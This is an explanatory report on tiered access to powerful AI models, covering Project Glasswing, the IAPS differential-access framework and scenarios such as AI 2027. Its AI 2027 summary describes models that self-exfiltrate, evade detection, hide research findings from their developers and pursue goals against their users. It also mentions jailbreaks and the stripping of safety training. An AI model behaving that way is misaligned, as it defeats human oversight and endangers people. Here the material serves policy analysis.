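# Tiered and Differential Access to Capable AI: Scenarios Between Lockdown and Open Release

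## What tiered access is and how it differs from lockdown and open release

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to launch partners including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix their code before attackers had a comparable tool.

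In tiered access, a developer offers several levels of access to a model, and users who pass stricter checks get more capability or fewer safeguards. Safeguards here are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit what people can do with a model. A trusted-access program is the scheme that admits users, and a developer or a government may run it. Vetted defenders are users whose identity and protective purpose have both been checked.

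Under tiered access, outsiders can get a dangerous capability, but somebody decides which ones based on what they are likely to do with it. This falls between lockdown and open diffusion. In a lockdown, governments ban the capability, or a single state or developer keeps it. In open diffusion, nearly everyone can get it with few checks. The boundaries are not sharp. A model that fifty companies may use is close to lockdown, and one available to anybody with a passport and a credit card is close to open diffusion.

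The aim behind most of these schemes is called differential access. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for cybersecurity, where it means shaping who can use AI capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers. The paper describes three approaches, and the summary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank behind the work, matches each to a level of risk. "Promote Access" suits lower-risk capabilities and can mean open access plus efforts to get defenders to adopt them. "Manage Access" combines controlled distribution with priority for certain defenders. "Deny by Default" limits the riskiest capabilities to a select few. Even this strictest approach gives some defenders access, which lockdown does not. Differential access is broader than tiered access because it also includes policies without tiers.

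### Dual use, hosted models and open weights

A dual-use capability can serve both protection and attack. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Finding such a flaw takes the same work whether the searcher means to report it or exploit it. A filter that checks only the request therefore has little evidence of intent, so developers turn to vetting the user. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) adds a second level of dual use, in which people can modify a system designed only for beneficial ends to serve harmful ones.

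A developer's control over how a model is used depends on where the model runs. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it behaves. With a hosted model, the developer or a cloud company keeps that file on its own servers, and users send requests over the internet. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can record it, refuse it, slow it down or close the user's account.

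Hosting a model lets a developer keep logs of its use, but doesn't guarantee that it will. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the current version, customers of its Mythos models must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, but some eligible customers who already had a no-retention arrangement can keep that arrangement for now. A developer can also revoke access to a model it hosts. In 2026, Anthropic cut off access to Mythos 5 under a US export-control directive, and later restored it for a set of American organizations.

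An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall such a model. They think licence terms are a weak substitute, and point to allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it. Retraining can also strip out a model's refusals. Toh and Jain (2026) collect the evidence in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, including an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Hosted models can be tampered with too, and another team removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service. But the provider of a hosted model can notice the attack and cut the customer off.

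A developer might seek a middle ground between lockdown and open release by sending a model's weights only to trusted people. Meta tried this with LLaMA in February 2023, approving researchers case by case. Brammer (2023) recounts in *How Does Access Impact Risk?* that the weights leaked online one week after the company began taking requests. Shevlane had pointed out the year before that a developer who gives out a copy cannot take it back or stop the recipient from passing it on. He compares hosted access to a keycard that lets its holder into certain rooms of a building.

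### Four things that people call restricted access

"Restricted access" can mean four different things, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

Early access gives defenders a capability before the public gets it. This gives vetted defenders a head start, during which they have the capability and attackers do not. Exclusive access gives the capability only to defenders, with no public release to follow. The two can overlap, as they did with Mythos Preview. Access to the model itself was exclusive because Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available, but access to the capability was early because Anthropic said its eventual goal was the safe use of models of the same class at scale.

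With graded safeguards, everyone uses the same model but with different limits. Claude Fable 5.2, open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.2, open only to vetted organizations, are the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas. Ordinary users may lose little as a result. Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervene. Since October 2026, Anthropic has also sorted security professionals into three levels, with reduced blocking for those who qualify.

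The weak point is that the public can now use the dangerous model, and only the safeguards prevent misuse. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote on June 2 that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of this capability. One week later, it announced Fable 5, a version of its Mythos class, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

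Active help means the money, staff and tools that let defenders put a model to use. In April, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. In August it added a $35 million fund of credits, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that developers still neglect this kind of help. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities often lack the people to supervise a new tool and fit it into old systems, so access alone may do little for them. The paper recommends that governments work out which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and fund engineers to install those tools. Governments could do all of this even if the model were open to everyone.

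### Scenarios and scenario families

Much of the thinking about these futures takes the form of scenarios. A scenario describes how events might unfold from a starting point through a chain of causes, without assigning a probability. By contrast, Anthropic made a forecast when it wrote in June 2026 that it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that forecast can be checked once the period ends. For a scenario in which rivals catch up in six months, readers can ask whether each step follows from the one before, and what a government in that position would wish it had done earlier. Detail makes a scenario easier to examine but less likely to come true as written, because every added event has to happen too.

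A scenario family is a group of imagined futures that share the same main driver, which in this case is who can use capable AI. The scenarios can differ in nearly everything else, including who keeps the list of users and whether the arrangement ends in a public release, a theft or a government takeover.

### Where the idea came from

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a well-known statement of the fear behind both lockdown and tiered access. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.

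Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make it extremely likely that civilization will be devastated, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

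The only general protection Bostrom finds is very intensive surveillance together with strong global governance, which amounts to a global lockdown. But he also describes partial protections that look much like tiered access. A small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. While a dangerous new technique still requires special equipment and training, screening the people in a few laboratories more closely could provide a "reprieve" of some years in which to prepare a more lasting protection. This is, in outline, the argument for a head start. It applies to software only by analogy, because no cyberattack has come near Bostrom's threshold, and defenders can patch a software flaw but may have no defense against the bomb in his example.

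Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had earlier proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defenses are in place before many powers can attack. This principle concerns which technology arrives first, so it fits a flaw-finding model badly, because the same model is both the dangerous technology and the protective one. Bostrom called developments that advance offense and defense equally "neutral" for security, except for those by countries "we identify as responsible", but the exception doesn't specify who "we" are. Differential access works like that exception, because it leaves the technology as it is and changes the order in which people get it.

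The practical forerunners of tiered access date from 2019 to 2023 and concern models far weaker than those of 2026. In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of its text-writing model GPT-2 because it worried about misuse of the larger ones. Bigger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. According to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), this approach, called staged release, was meant to leave time between versions to analyze risks and benefits. Four research institutions, including Cornell University, received the full model early to study it.

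By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet nobody had publicly released a model of the full size. The company Hugging Face, for example, decided against releasing the large version. When OpenAI published the last version, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it conceded that motivated actors could replicate such models without any release. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't settle his question, because it is equally consistent with a delay that worked and a model that was never very dangerous.

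Shevlane reserves the term "structured access" for an arm's-length arrangement with two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from getting around those limits by altering or copying the model. His main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through its own servers. The company allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Shevlane does not count its predecessor, GPT-2, as structured access, because OpenAI controlled only which files it published, and anyone who had a file could do anything with it.

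Critics could object that this concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replies that open release gives each person the freedom to use a model but no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could take over decisions about access. As of 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI run their own trusted-access programs.

Brammer, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, treated access as a gradient of seven levels rather than a choice between open and closed. The levels are fully closed, publication of a paper, query access through an API, modular access through an API, gated download, ungated download, and fully open. She and a working group of experts concluded that the risk of malicious use rises with access, while the risk of reinforcing social bias fluctuates. The group based some of these ratings on its own judgment because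 data was lacking.

The gradient mostly describes what a developer hands over, not who receives it. In the 2026 programs, two people can query the same hosted model and get different answers because one of them has passed a check. Toh and Jain propose basing regulation on that difference, with separate tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work. Public bodies would administer the tiers instead of developers.

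### What decides whether it lasts

A head start lasts until attackers get the capability, so its length depends largely on the replication lag, the time between a restricted model's first appearance and that of a comparable model from another developer, closed or open-weight. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by about eight months. Attackers can also get the capability sooner through a stolen file, a resold account, or a rival developer's model trained on the restricted model's answers.

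Defenders meanwhile have to use the time to fix flaws, which has turned out to be slower than finding them. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June 2026, and the company named verifying, disclosing and patching them as the bottleneck.

Deciding who gets access is also political. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they help decide which defenders get the strongest tools, but the suspension of Mythos 5 showed that a government can overrule them. It is still unsettled who should choose the defenders and where an organization that fails the check could appeal.

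## How AI scenarios use restricted access, and how they bring it to an end

In the best-known AI scenarios, a company or a state usually keeps the strongest model to itself and uses it to speed up AI research or get ahead of a rival. Outsiders rarely get the model early to protect others, the way Anthropic's partners did in 2026, and they play only small parts when they do.

### *AI 2027*: the company keeps its best models

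In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine an American company, OpenBrain, whose models speed up its research until the models outdo humans at every task. They meant the story as a prediction, not a recommendation, and gave it two endings. In November 2025 they added a note to the AI Futures Project's web version, saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The order and spacing of events therefore matter more than the dates.

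At first OpenBrain holds little back. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. In early 2026, several public models, including an open-weight one, match or beat Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which it had been using for its own research. Agent-1 is good at hacking and could help terrorists design biological weapons, but OpenBrain assures the government that it has trained the model to refuse malicious requests.

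In AI 2027, the lockdown begins in January 2027 with Agent-2. OpenBrain's safety team finds that the model might be able to break into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing Agent-2, but AI 2027 puts "responsibly" in scare quotes when describing the decision and adds that the company wants to focus on its own research. About 250 people know what the model can do, 200 at OpenBrain and 50 in the US government. Several people on the project are spying for China.

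Ten of the officials come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps American organizations defend their networks. When OpenBrain presents Agent-2 in February, officials care most about cyberwarfare, because thousands of copies could find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders could respond. But in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the agency never gives the model to a utility or a software company, and there is no program like Project Glasswing.

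OpenBrain's monopoly on Agent-2 lasts about a month. OpenBrain's security can hold off criminal gangs, but not a determined state. In February, Chinese intelligence gets in with an insider's administrator credentials, extracts the encryption keys and copies the weights in pieces from about 25 servers. The AI Futures Project imagines the active part of the operation taking less than two hours.

The theft helps China but does not give the public access to the model, because China keeps its copy to itself. China still trails OpenBrain. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, narrows the gap from about six months in mid-2026 to two months in August 2027, but it advances at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. The White House meanwhile tightens security, and China has to train its own models from then on, although one remaining spy passes on research secrets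 until August.

America's allies also lack access. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it takes "deployment" to mean only external deployment, so the British government learns nothing about models used inside the company. In August the White House gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance limited access to some isolated copies of Agent-3, the next model. This is the closest the main story comes to tiered access, and it is meant to win goodwill for a possible conflict, not to repair allied computers. By October the allies have realized that they were getting "glimpses of obsolete models".

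In July, competition again pushes OpenBrain to give the public access to a model. Other American companies release models that approach OpenBrain's January level, and OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper. In the week before the release, an outside evaluator retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs. The government believes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. The release is tolerable because the model resists jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's refusals) and the weights stay on OpenBrain's servers, although China stole a model from the company only five months earlier.

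The story splits in October, after a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. A committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using the model. In the ending where they keep using it, its successor, Agent-5, is available at several levels of access by December. The most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly. A wider group in government, business and the media can choose from smaller products that Agent-5 has designed. The public gets Agent-5 itself only in mid-2028, once OpenBrain has good evidence that the model will always refuse malicious requests.

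A footnote confirms that the evidence is correct, but it does not change the outcome. Agent-5 serves Agent-4's goals rather than its users', and the AI that replaces it kills almost everyone in 2030. Checking who can use a model protects against misuse, but not against harm the model causes in pursuing its own goals.

In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain quickly vets several dozen outside specialists in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. With five times as much expertise, the project discovers that Agent-4 has been hiding its research findings, and shuts the model down. Vetted outsiders finally use their access to a restricted model to protect people, in this case from the model itself.

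The President then uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the five closest American competitors' advanced AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials now controls the strongest models. Its members argue about who may ask for campaign advice in the 2028 election, and settle on equal access for the two major parties, partly because a member might otherwise go public. In May 2028 ordinary people get a smaller version of the latest model, which has secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI.

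### The missing open-weight models

*AI 2027* includes one open-weight model, in early 2026, and after that only remarks that activists talk about open source. This is a large gap, because open-weight equivalents would undo much of what the characters do to control access. If open-weight models trail the leading models by eight months, as Ee and Kraprayoon estimate, anyone could download an equivalent of Agent-2 by about September 2027. North Korea or a criminal group could then run it without safeguards. A slowdown might make this worse by delaying stronger AI defenses while open-weight models kept improving.

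One reply is that events in the scenario move quickly, and a year-old model may hardly matter if AI research is accelerating explosively. By the time an open-weight Agent-2 appeared, the leading developers would have far stronger systems that could watch for terrorist groups, stop most of them and limit the damage from the rest. There may also be very few groups that want to start a pandemic and lack only the technical knowledge.

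This reply is weaker than it looks. The AI Futures Project thinks the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, going from an AI that is a useful research engineer to one that surpasses everyone at everything would take about five years instead of one, and models eight months behind would be dangerous for most of that time. The reply also relies on pervasive surveillance by a few superhuman systems, which comes close to the global lockdown that Bostrom described. The number of groups that lack only knowledge is hard to estimate, since a group that never gets far leaves little trace.

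### Control against distribution

*AI 2027* treats access mainly as a by-product of a race. In July 2026 the computer scientist Boaz Barak, of Harvard and OpenAI, made it a central question in an essay on how the arrival of human-level AI could go very badly by about 2030. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* he sorts the possible disasters into five overlapping families:

- catastrophic misuse, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack
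- loss of control over misaligned AI
- concentration of power among a few people
- a geopolitical shift toward authoritarian countries
- a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures combine

Barak groups scenarios by the kind of disaster rather than by who can use AI. He treats access as a separate axis, running from control to distribution, that applies across the groups. Toward the control end, governments and companies reserve frontier models for the state or trusted parties and restrict open-source models. Toward the distribution end, they spread AI widely and make its use in government and inside the labs more transparent. A measure against one disaster can make another more likely. For instance, restricting a model to keep it from terrorists also keeps it from journalists and others who might use it to check the government.

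Barak rejects both extremes but leans toward distribution, and wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks. He thinks the most likely bad outcome is the hot mess, and sketches a version in which people blame AI for job losses and turn against it, which slows data center construction. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. Then terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and blocks the general release of all new models.

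From then on, only the AI companies and the national security agencies use frontier models, and the companies use them mainly for research on the next ones. Barak doesn't say how long this lasts. China drops open-source development and starts a secret program of its own. Each side fears the other, until one believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. Nobody in this sketch uses the restricted models to repair hospitals' computers or prepare for the next attack, so it describes lockdown, and tiered access is at most an option that nobody takes.

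Barak opposes reserving models for a chosen few. He argues that training new AI systems and national security are the riskiest uses, so if a model is reliable enough for those, a company should be able to build good enough safeguards for the public as well. This doesn't quite follow, because a billion users will try things that a small group of employees will not. Barak concedes the difference but answers that failures in closed settings are more likely to go unnoticed. Agent-4 is the sort of case he has in mind. Barak works for a company that sells AI to the public, though he writes that his opinions are his own.

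Government planners have tended to focus instead on how many developers will lead. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Canadian government held a workshop in Ottawa for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) builds its five scenarios from three variables: how fast capabilities grow, how well people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are.

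In the mildest scenario, AI stalls at about its current level. In "Precarious Precipice", AI is more advanced but still below human level. Most users can control their systems, but society as a whole becomes vulnerable. The other three scenarios involve superintelligence. In "Hypercompetition", two or more developers control it, which risks an extremely fast war. In "Hyperpower", a single developer or state controls it, which risks global tyranny. In the last scenario, nobody can control it.

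"Hyperpower" is the most extreme form of lockdown, in which only one actor has access. Its premise doesn't specify how long this lasts, and the proposed response is international cooperation to make the system serve humanity. Tiered access is only implied. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend limiting the spread of systems that could greatly help malicious actors carry out catastrophic attacks, along with stronger cyber defenses and better detection of new pathogens. Limiting a system's spread means that somebody still has it, but the recommendation doesn't specify whether defenders would.

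The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also makes the number of leading developers a main variable, but its *Advanced AI possible futures* includes open-weight models, both as a protection against concentrated power and as a source of misuse that calls for strong defenses. The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* goes further toward distribution with a future called d/acc (defensive acceleration), in which defensive technology spreads widely, which would remove the need for a list of approved defenders.

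### Scenarios written after Mythos

Since April 2026, writers have been able to start from a real trusted-access program. Reis's *The Mythos Threshold* begins its speculative timeline through 2028 with Project Glasswing, which gave vetted users a model first. But Reis writes about a model that "starts thinking for itself", so the danger he explores comes more from the model than from the choice of who gets access.

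*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's successor to *AI 2027*, presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and treats models like Mythos as warnings. According to *Introducing Plan A*, several "Mythos moments" convince the US government that it is losing control. Analysts warn that China would continue if America slowed down alone, so the President proposes a joint regulatory system, and China agrees. The two governments delay superintelligence for everyone from 2030 to 2040.

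In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its writers said that many people would have access to weaker systems, at roughly human level, for many years. The plan therefore sits at both ends of Barak's axis, because it would strictly control what developers may build but widely distribute what they have already built. OpenBrain does the reverse, since it races ahead and keeps the results to itself. Barak was pleasantly surprised by how much the plan relies on open research and broad access. But the plan depends on an agreement between two rivals that have to be able to check on each other.

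Middle powers might be shut out even without such an agreement. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, argued after the Mythos announcement that security and cost would soon limit access to frontier AI. Many of these countries had planned to get by with models that were good enough, which works only if defenders everywhere get important capabilities before attackers do. A country could also pass every security check and still be unable to pay. The computing shortage Barak describes has the same effect within a single country.

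### Four ways restricted access can end

None of these writers classifies the ways restricted access ends, but their stories and the programs of 2026 suggest four. An arrangement can go through more than one of them, because each new model begins a new head start.

In the best case, defenders use the head start to gain an advantage that lasts after attackers catch up. This assumes that defenders can fix flaws faster than new ones appear, even after everyone has the same tools. Barak gives some reasons to expect this. If writing code costs almost nothing, companies no longer have to choose between new features and security repairs. Even a small charity could have AI agents that install updates and watch its network around the clock, and eventually programmers might prove mathematically that complex, widely used software works as intended. He warns that attackers may adopt AI sooner in the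 short run, which a head start for defenders is meant to prevent.

But a lead in AI can be used for attack as easily as for defense. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, America and China are in a cyberwar deadlock while their models are about equal. Once OpenBrain pulls ahead, American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them slow Chinese AI progress by 40%, up from about 25% before. A lasting advantage for defenders therefore also depends on whether whoever gets the model first wants to fix security flaws.

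The head start may instead run out, leaving the capability open to nearly everyone. This happens only if a competitor can reproduce the model and is willing to sell or publish it, and no government stops it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain twice releases a model because competitors are catching up. The law and policy journal Just Security notes that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, partly by training on those models' output. The delay has still served its purpose if defenders have repaired the most important systems by the time the capability spreads.

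Restricted access can also turn into lockdown or concentrated power. That requires an authority that can restrain every leading developer, including foreign ones. It also requires insiders who benefit from excluding others. In Barak's "hot mess" scenario, the US government controls American developers but not Chinese ones, so its restrictions lead to a secret arms race. In *AI 2027*, the government can merge the American companies but still has to deal with DeepCent. A trusted-access program could make this ending easier to reach because it already has a list of users and a way to cut them off, so a panicked government would only need to remove names.

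A leak can also end restricted access early, if stealing the model or getting access to it is quicker than building another. The damage depends on what leaks and who gets it. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Stolen weights can do more lasting damage, though the thief may have reasons to keep them private, as China does in *AI 2027*. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the AI Futures Project's variant of that story, China also steals Agent-2, but DeepCent adapts the model and plans to release it as Deep-1.

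## The case for giving a small group of defenders a head start

Most supporters of a head start expect attackers to get the capability soon whatever one company does, and they want defenders to use it before then. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it warned that such abilities would spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, called the project "really necessary". He estimated that open-weight models would match the leading ones at finding bugs in about six months, after which every ransomware gang could find flaws and turn them into weapons at very little cost.

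A head start of a few months can be enough because a small number of organizations write the software that nearly everyone else runs. It would be far too short if every hospital and school had to find its own flaws. In their differential-access paper for IAPS, Ee and colleagues list some of these organizations with figures from around 2025. Apple had 2.35 billion active devices, Windows had 73% of the desktop market, and Linux had 63% of the server market. When one of these organizations fixes a flaw and sends out an update, it protects people who have never used the model, such as the staff of a clinic that can't afford an AI specialist but can install a Windows update.

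Keeping the model from everyone would also create a risk, which Ee and colleagues call an "offensive overhang". A hostile state could build or steal a comparable model anyway, and defenders would then face it without having used anything like it.

### How the IAPS framework assigns access

Ee and colleagues turned this reasoning into a procedure for developers in May 2025, almost a year before Glasswing. The developer first measures how good its model is at cyber tasks, as a rough proxy for risk. Ee and colleagues suggest using a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 for no skill, through apprentice (2) and expert (4), to the level of a well-resourced state (6). The model gets a separate score for each kind of task, such as finding flaws or evading detection. The developer would use the highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another would be treated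 as a 5.

A higher score calls for a stricter approach, though the framework has no rigid cut-offs. Promote Access suits models about as capable as the open-source ones already in circulation, because restricting them would mostly hold back defenders. Manage Access suits medium and higher risks, if the developer can check who its users are and control what each can do. Deny by Default is for extreme cases, such as a system that gives a poorly funded hacker the abilities of a state, or one that exploits flaws so quickly that the usual process for reporting them breaks down. Developers can justify a less strict approach by adding safeguards. They also have to allow for outsiders, who can greatly improve a model's hacking at little cost by connecting it to the right tools.

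The approach also depends on who is asking. Ee and colleagues rate defenders by criticality, meaning how much other people and systems depend on them, and by maturity, meaning how secure they are and how easily they can adopt new tools. This produces three types that deserve priority:

- Keystone Defenders are both critical and mature. Examples are Microsoft, the large cloud companies and government cyber agencies.
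- Low-Maturity Critical Actors, such as many power and water utilities, are just as important but struggle to use new AI tools.
- Force Multipliers are skilled but individually less critical. They include independent researchers, universities and people who hunt bugs for rewards.

Ee and colleagues would give access to the first two groups before the Force Multipliers, who are too numerous and scattered for a developer to supervise easily. If a model suddenly became more dangerous, the Force Multipliers would probably be among the first to lose access.

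Utilities are harder to help. Their control systems may be decades old and cut off from outside networks, and strict rules slow changes. Ee and colleagues therefore recommend working through the companies that supply and protect utilities. Misconfiguration was the main or larger cause of all five infrastructure attacks or campaigns that their paper examines. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the hackers needed no major software flaw because the company's remote-access system didn't require a second proof of identity. Better source code would not have stopped them, but a model testing the live network might have found the gap.

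The "Rapid Response Force of Keystone Defenders", one of the paper's four example schemes, illustrates the whole procedure. It aims to find flaws before software ships, because repairs after release are slow and AI could make attackers much faster. After release, somebody has to find the flaw, the company has to write a patch, and customers have to install it. This takes weeks or months when everyone acts quickly, and it can take years. The US National Security Agency exploited one flaw from at least 2012 until it was disclosed and repaired in 2017.

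To give defenders a head start, the developer invites a small group of organizations whose products have millions or billions of users, and possibly governments and nonprofits such as the Linux Foundation. The developer chooses Manage Access because the model is powerful but these members can handle it. Members use the model to test unreleased code, write patches faster and look for intruders in their own networks. In return, they prove their identity and accept monitoring.

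If the model also contains extensive knowledge of biology, the developer may limit that knowledge in case a member's employee wants to misuse it. Members need ways to cooperate without revealing trade secrets to each other. Governments can contribute money or protection from antitrust suits, but Ee and colleagues want that protection designed carefully so that it doesn't unduly favor established companies.

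### Project Glasswing as a design

Project Glasswing closely resembles this scheme. Ee and colleagues' table of Keystone Defenders lists Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco, all of which were launch partners (Linux through the Linux Foundation). The other five launch partners were Broadcom, Google, JPMorganChase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks, and the program had about 50 partners in total in April 2026. The table also lists government cyber agencies. None were launch partners, but Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior US officials beforehand.

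Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, nearly all without human steering, and that every major operating system and browser had some of them. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's greatest concern was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits, meaning working attacks, and to link them into complete break-ins. In one test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model produced only two (Schneier and Lie, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, 2026). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes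 Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked for an attack overnight and had a working one by morning.

Attackers need working exploits, but a maintainer can often fix a flaw once someone points it out. A model that is much better at building exploits therefore helps criminals more than maintainers, which is one reason to give defenders a head start.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently. The Decoder reports that it was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack, which the institute thinks would take human experts around 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But it could not reliably attack hardened networks autonomously, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The results support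 Anthropic's claim of a large advance, but they also suggest that ordinary precautions still gave well-defended organizations some protection.

Partners received the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software, which could include simulated attacks and tests of finished programs without their source code. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #2*, notes that Anthropic planned to monitor partners for misuse but not to block their requests, because blocking would hinder legitimate work. Once the $100 million in usage credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that Anthropic chose all the partners itself and that outside researchers could use only public models.

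At first, partners also had to keep their findings largely inside the program. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* cites an Anthropic spokeswoman who said the partners had asked for confidentiality. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Anthropic changed the rules in May to let partners share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, provided they follow the usual norms for disclosing flaws. Supporters of a head start should welcome this change, because their argument depends on the benefits reaching people outside the group. It doesn't satisfy critics who object that the same few dozen organizations still see everything first.

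On June 2, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries would join Project Glasswing once they met its security requirements. Many came from industries with little presence in the original group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic looked for organizations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. BT became the first British company to say publicly that it had joined (Hale, 2026), and the computer maker Oxide followed in July (Oxide, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced that existing members would move into one of its new access tiers.

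Counting the people an attack could affect follows from the argument about reach. In Ee and colleagues' terms, the count measures criticality, and the security requirements measure part of maturity. But the count gives more weight to widespread harm than to severe local harm. An attack on a regional hospital that wrote its own patient-records system would affect far fewer than 100 million people, so the program would help the hospital only through its suppliers.

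Schneier and Lie think early access for the largest vendors is sensible, but they worry about specialized software such as industrial controls, medical devices and regional banking systems. Mythos was probably trained on less of this code and may be worse at attacking it unaided. An attacker who knows the field could make up for that weakness, and fifty companies are unlikely to have the expertise to find the flaws first. Schneier and Lie would also give controlled access to academics and specialists. Anthropic seems to accept part of this criticism, since it expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need the most advanced tools.

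### The comparison with vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers already give defenders something like a head start. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The maintainer can repair the flaw before criminals hear about it, and the deadline discourages the maintainer from ignoring the report. Schneier and Lie describe Glasswing as, in many respects, the kind of responsible disclosure researchers have long wanted. Ee and colleagues made the same connection in 2025, when they suggested that major software developers might get 90 days with a new model to search their own systems.

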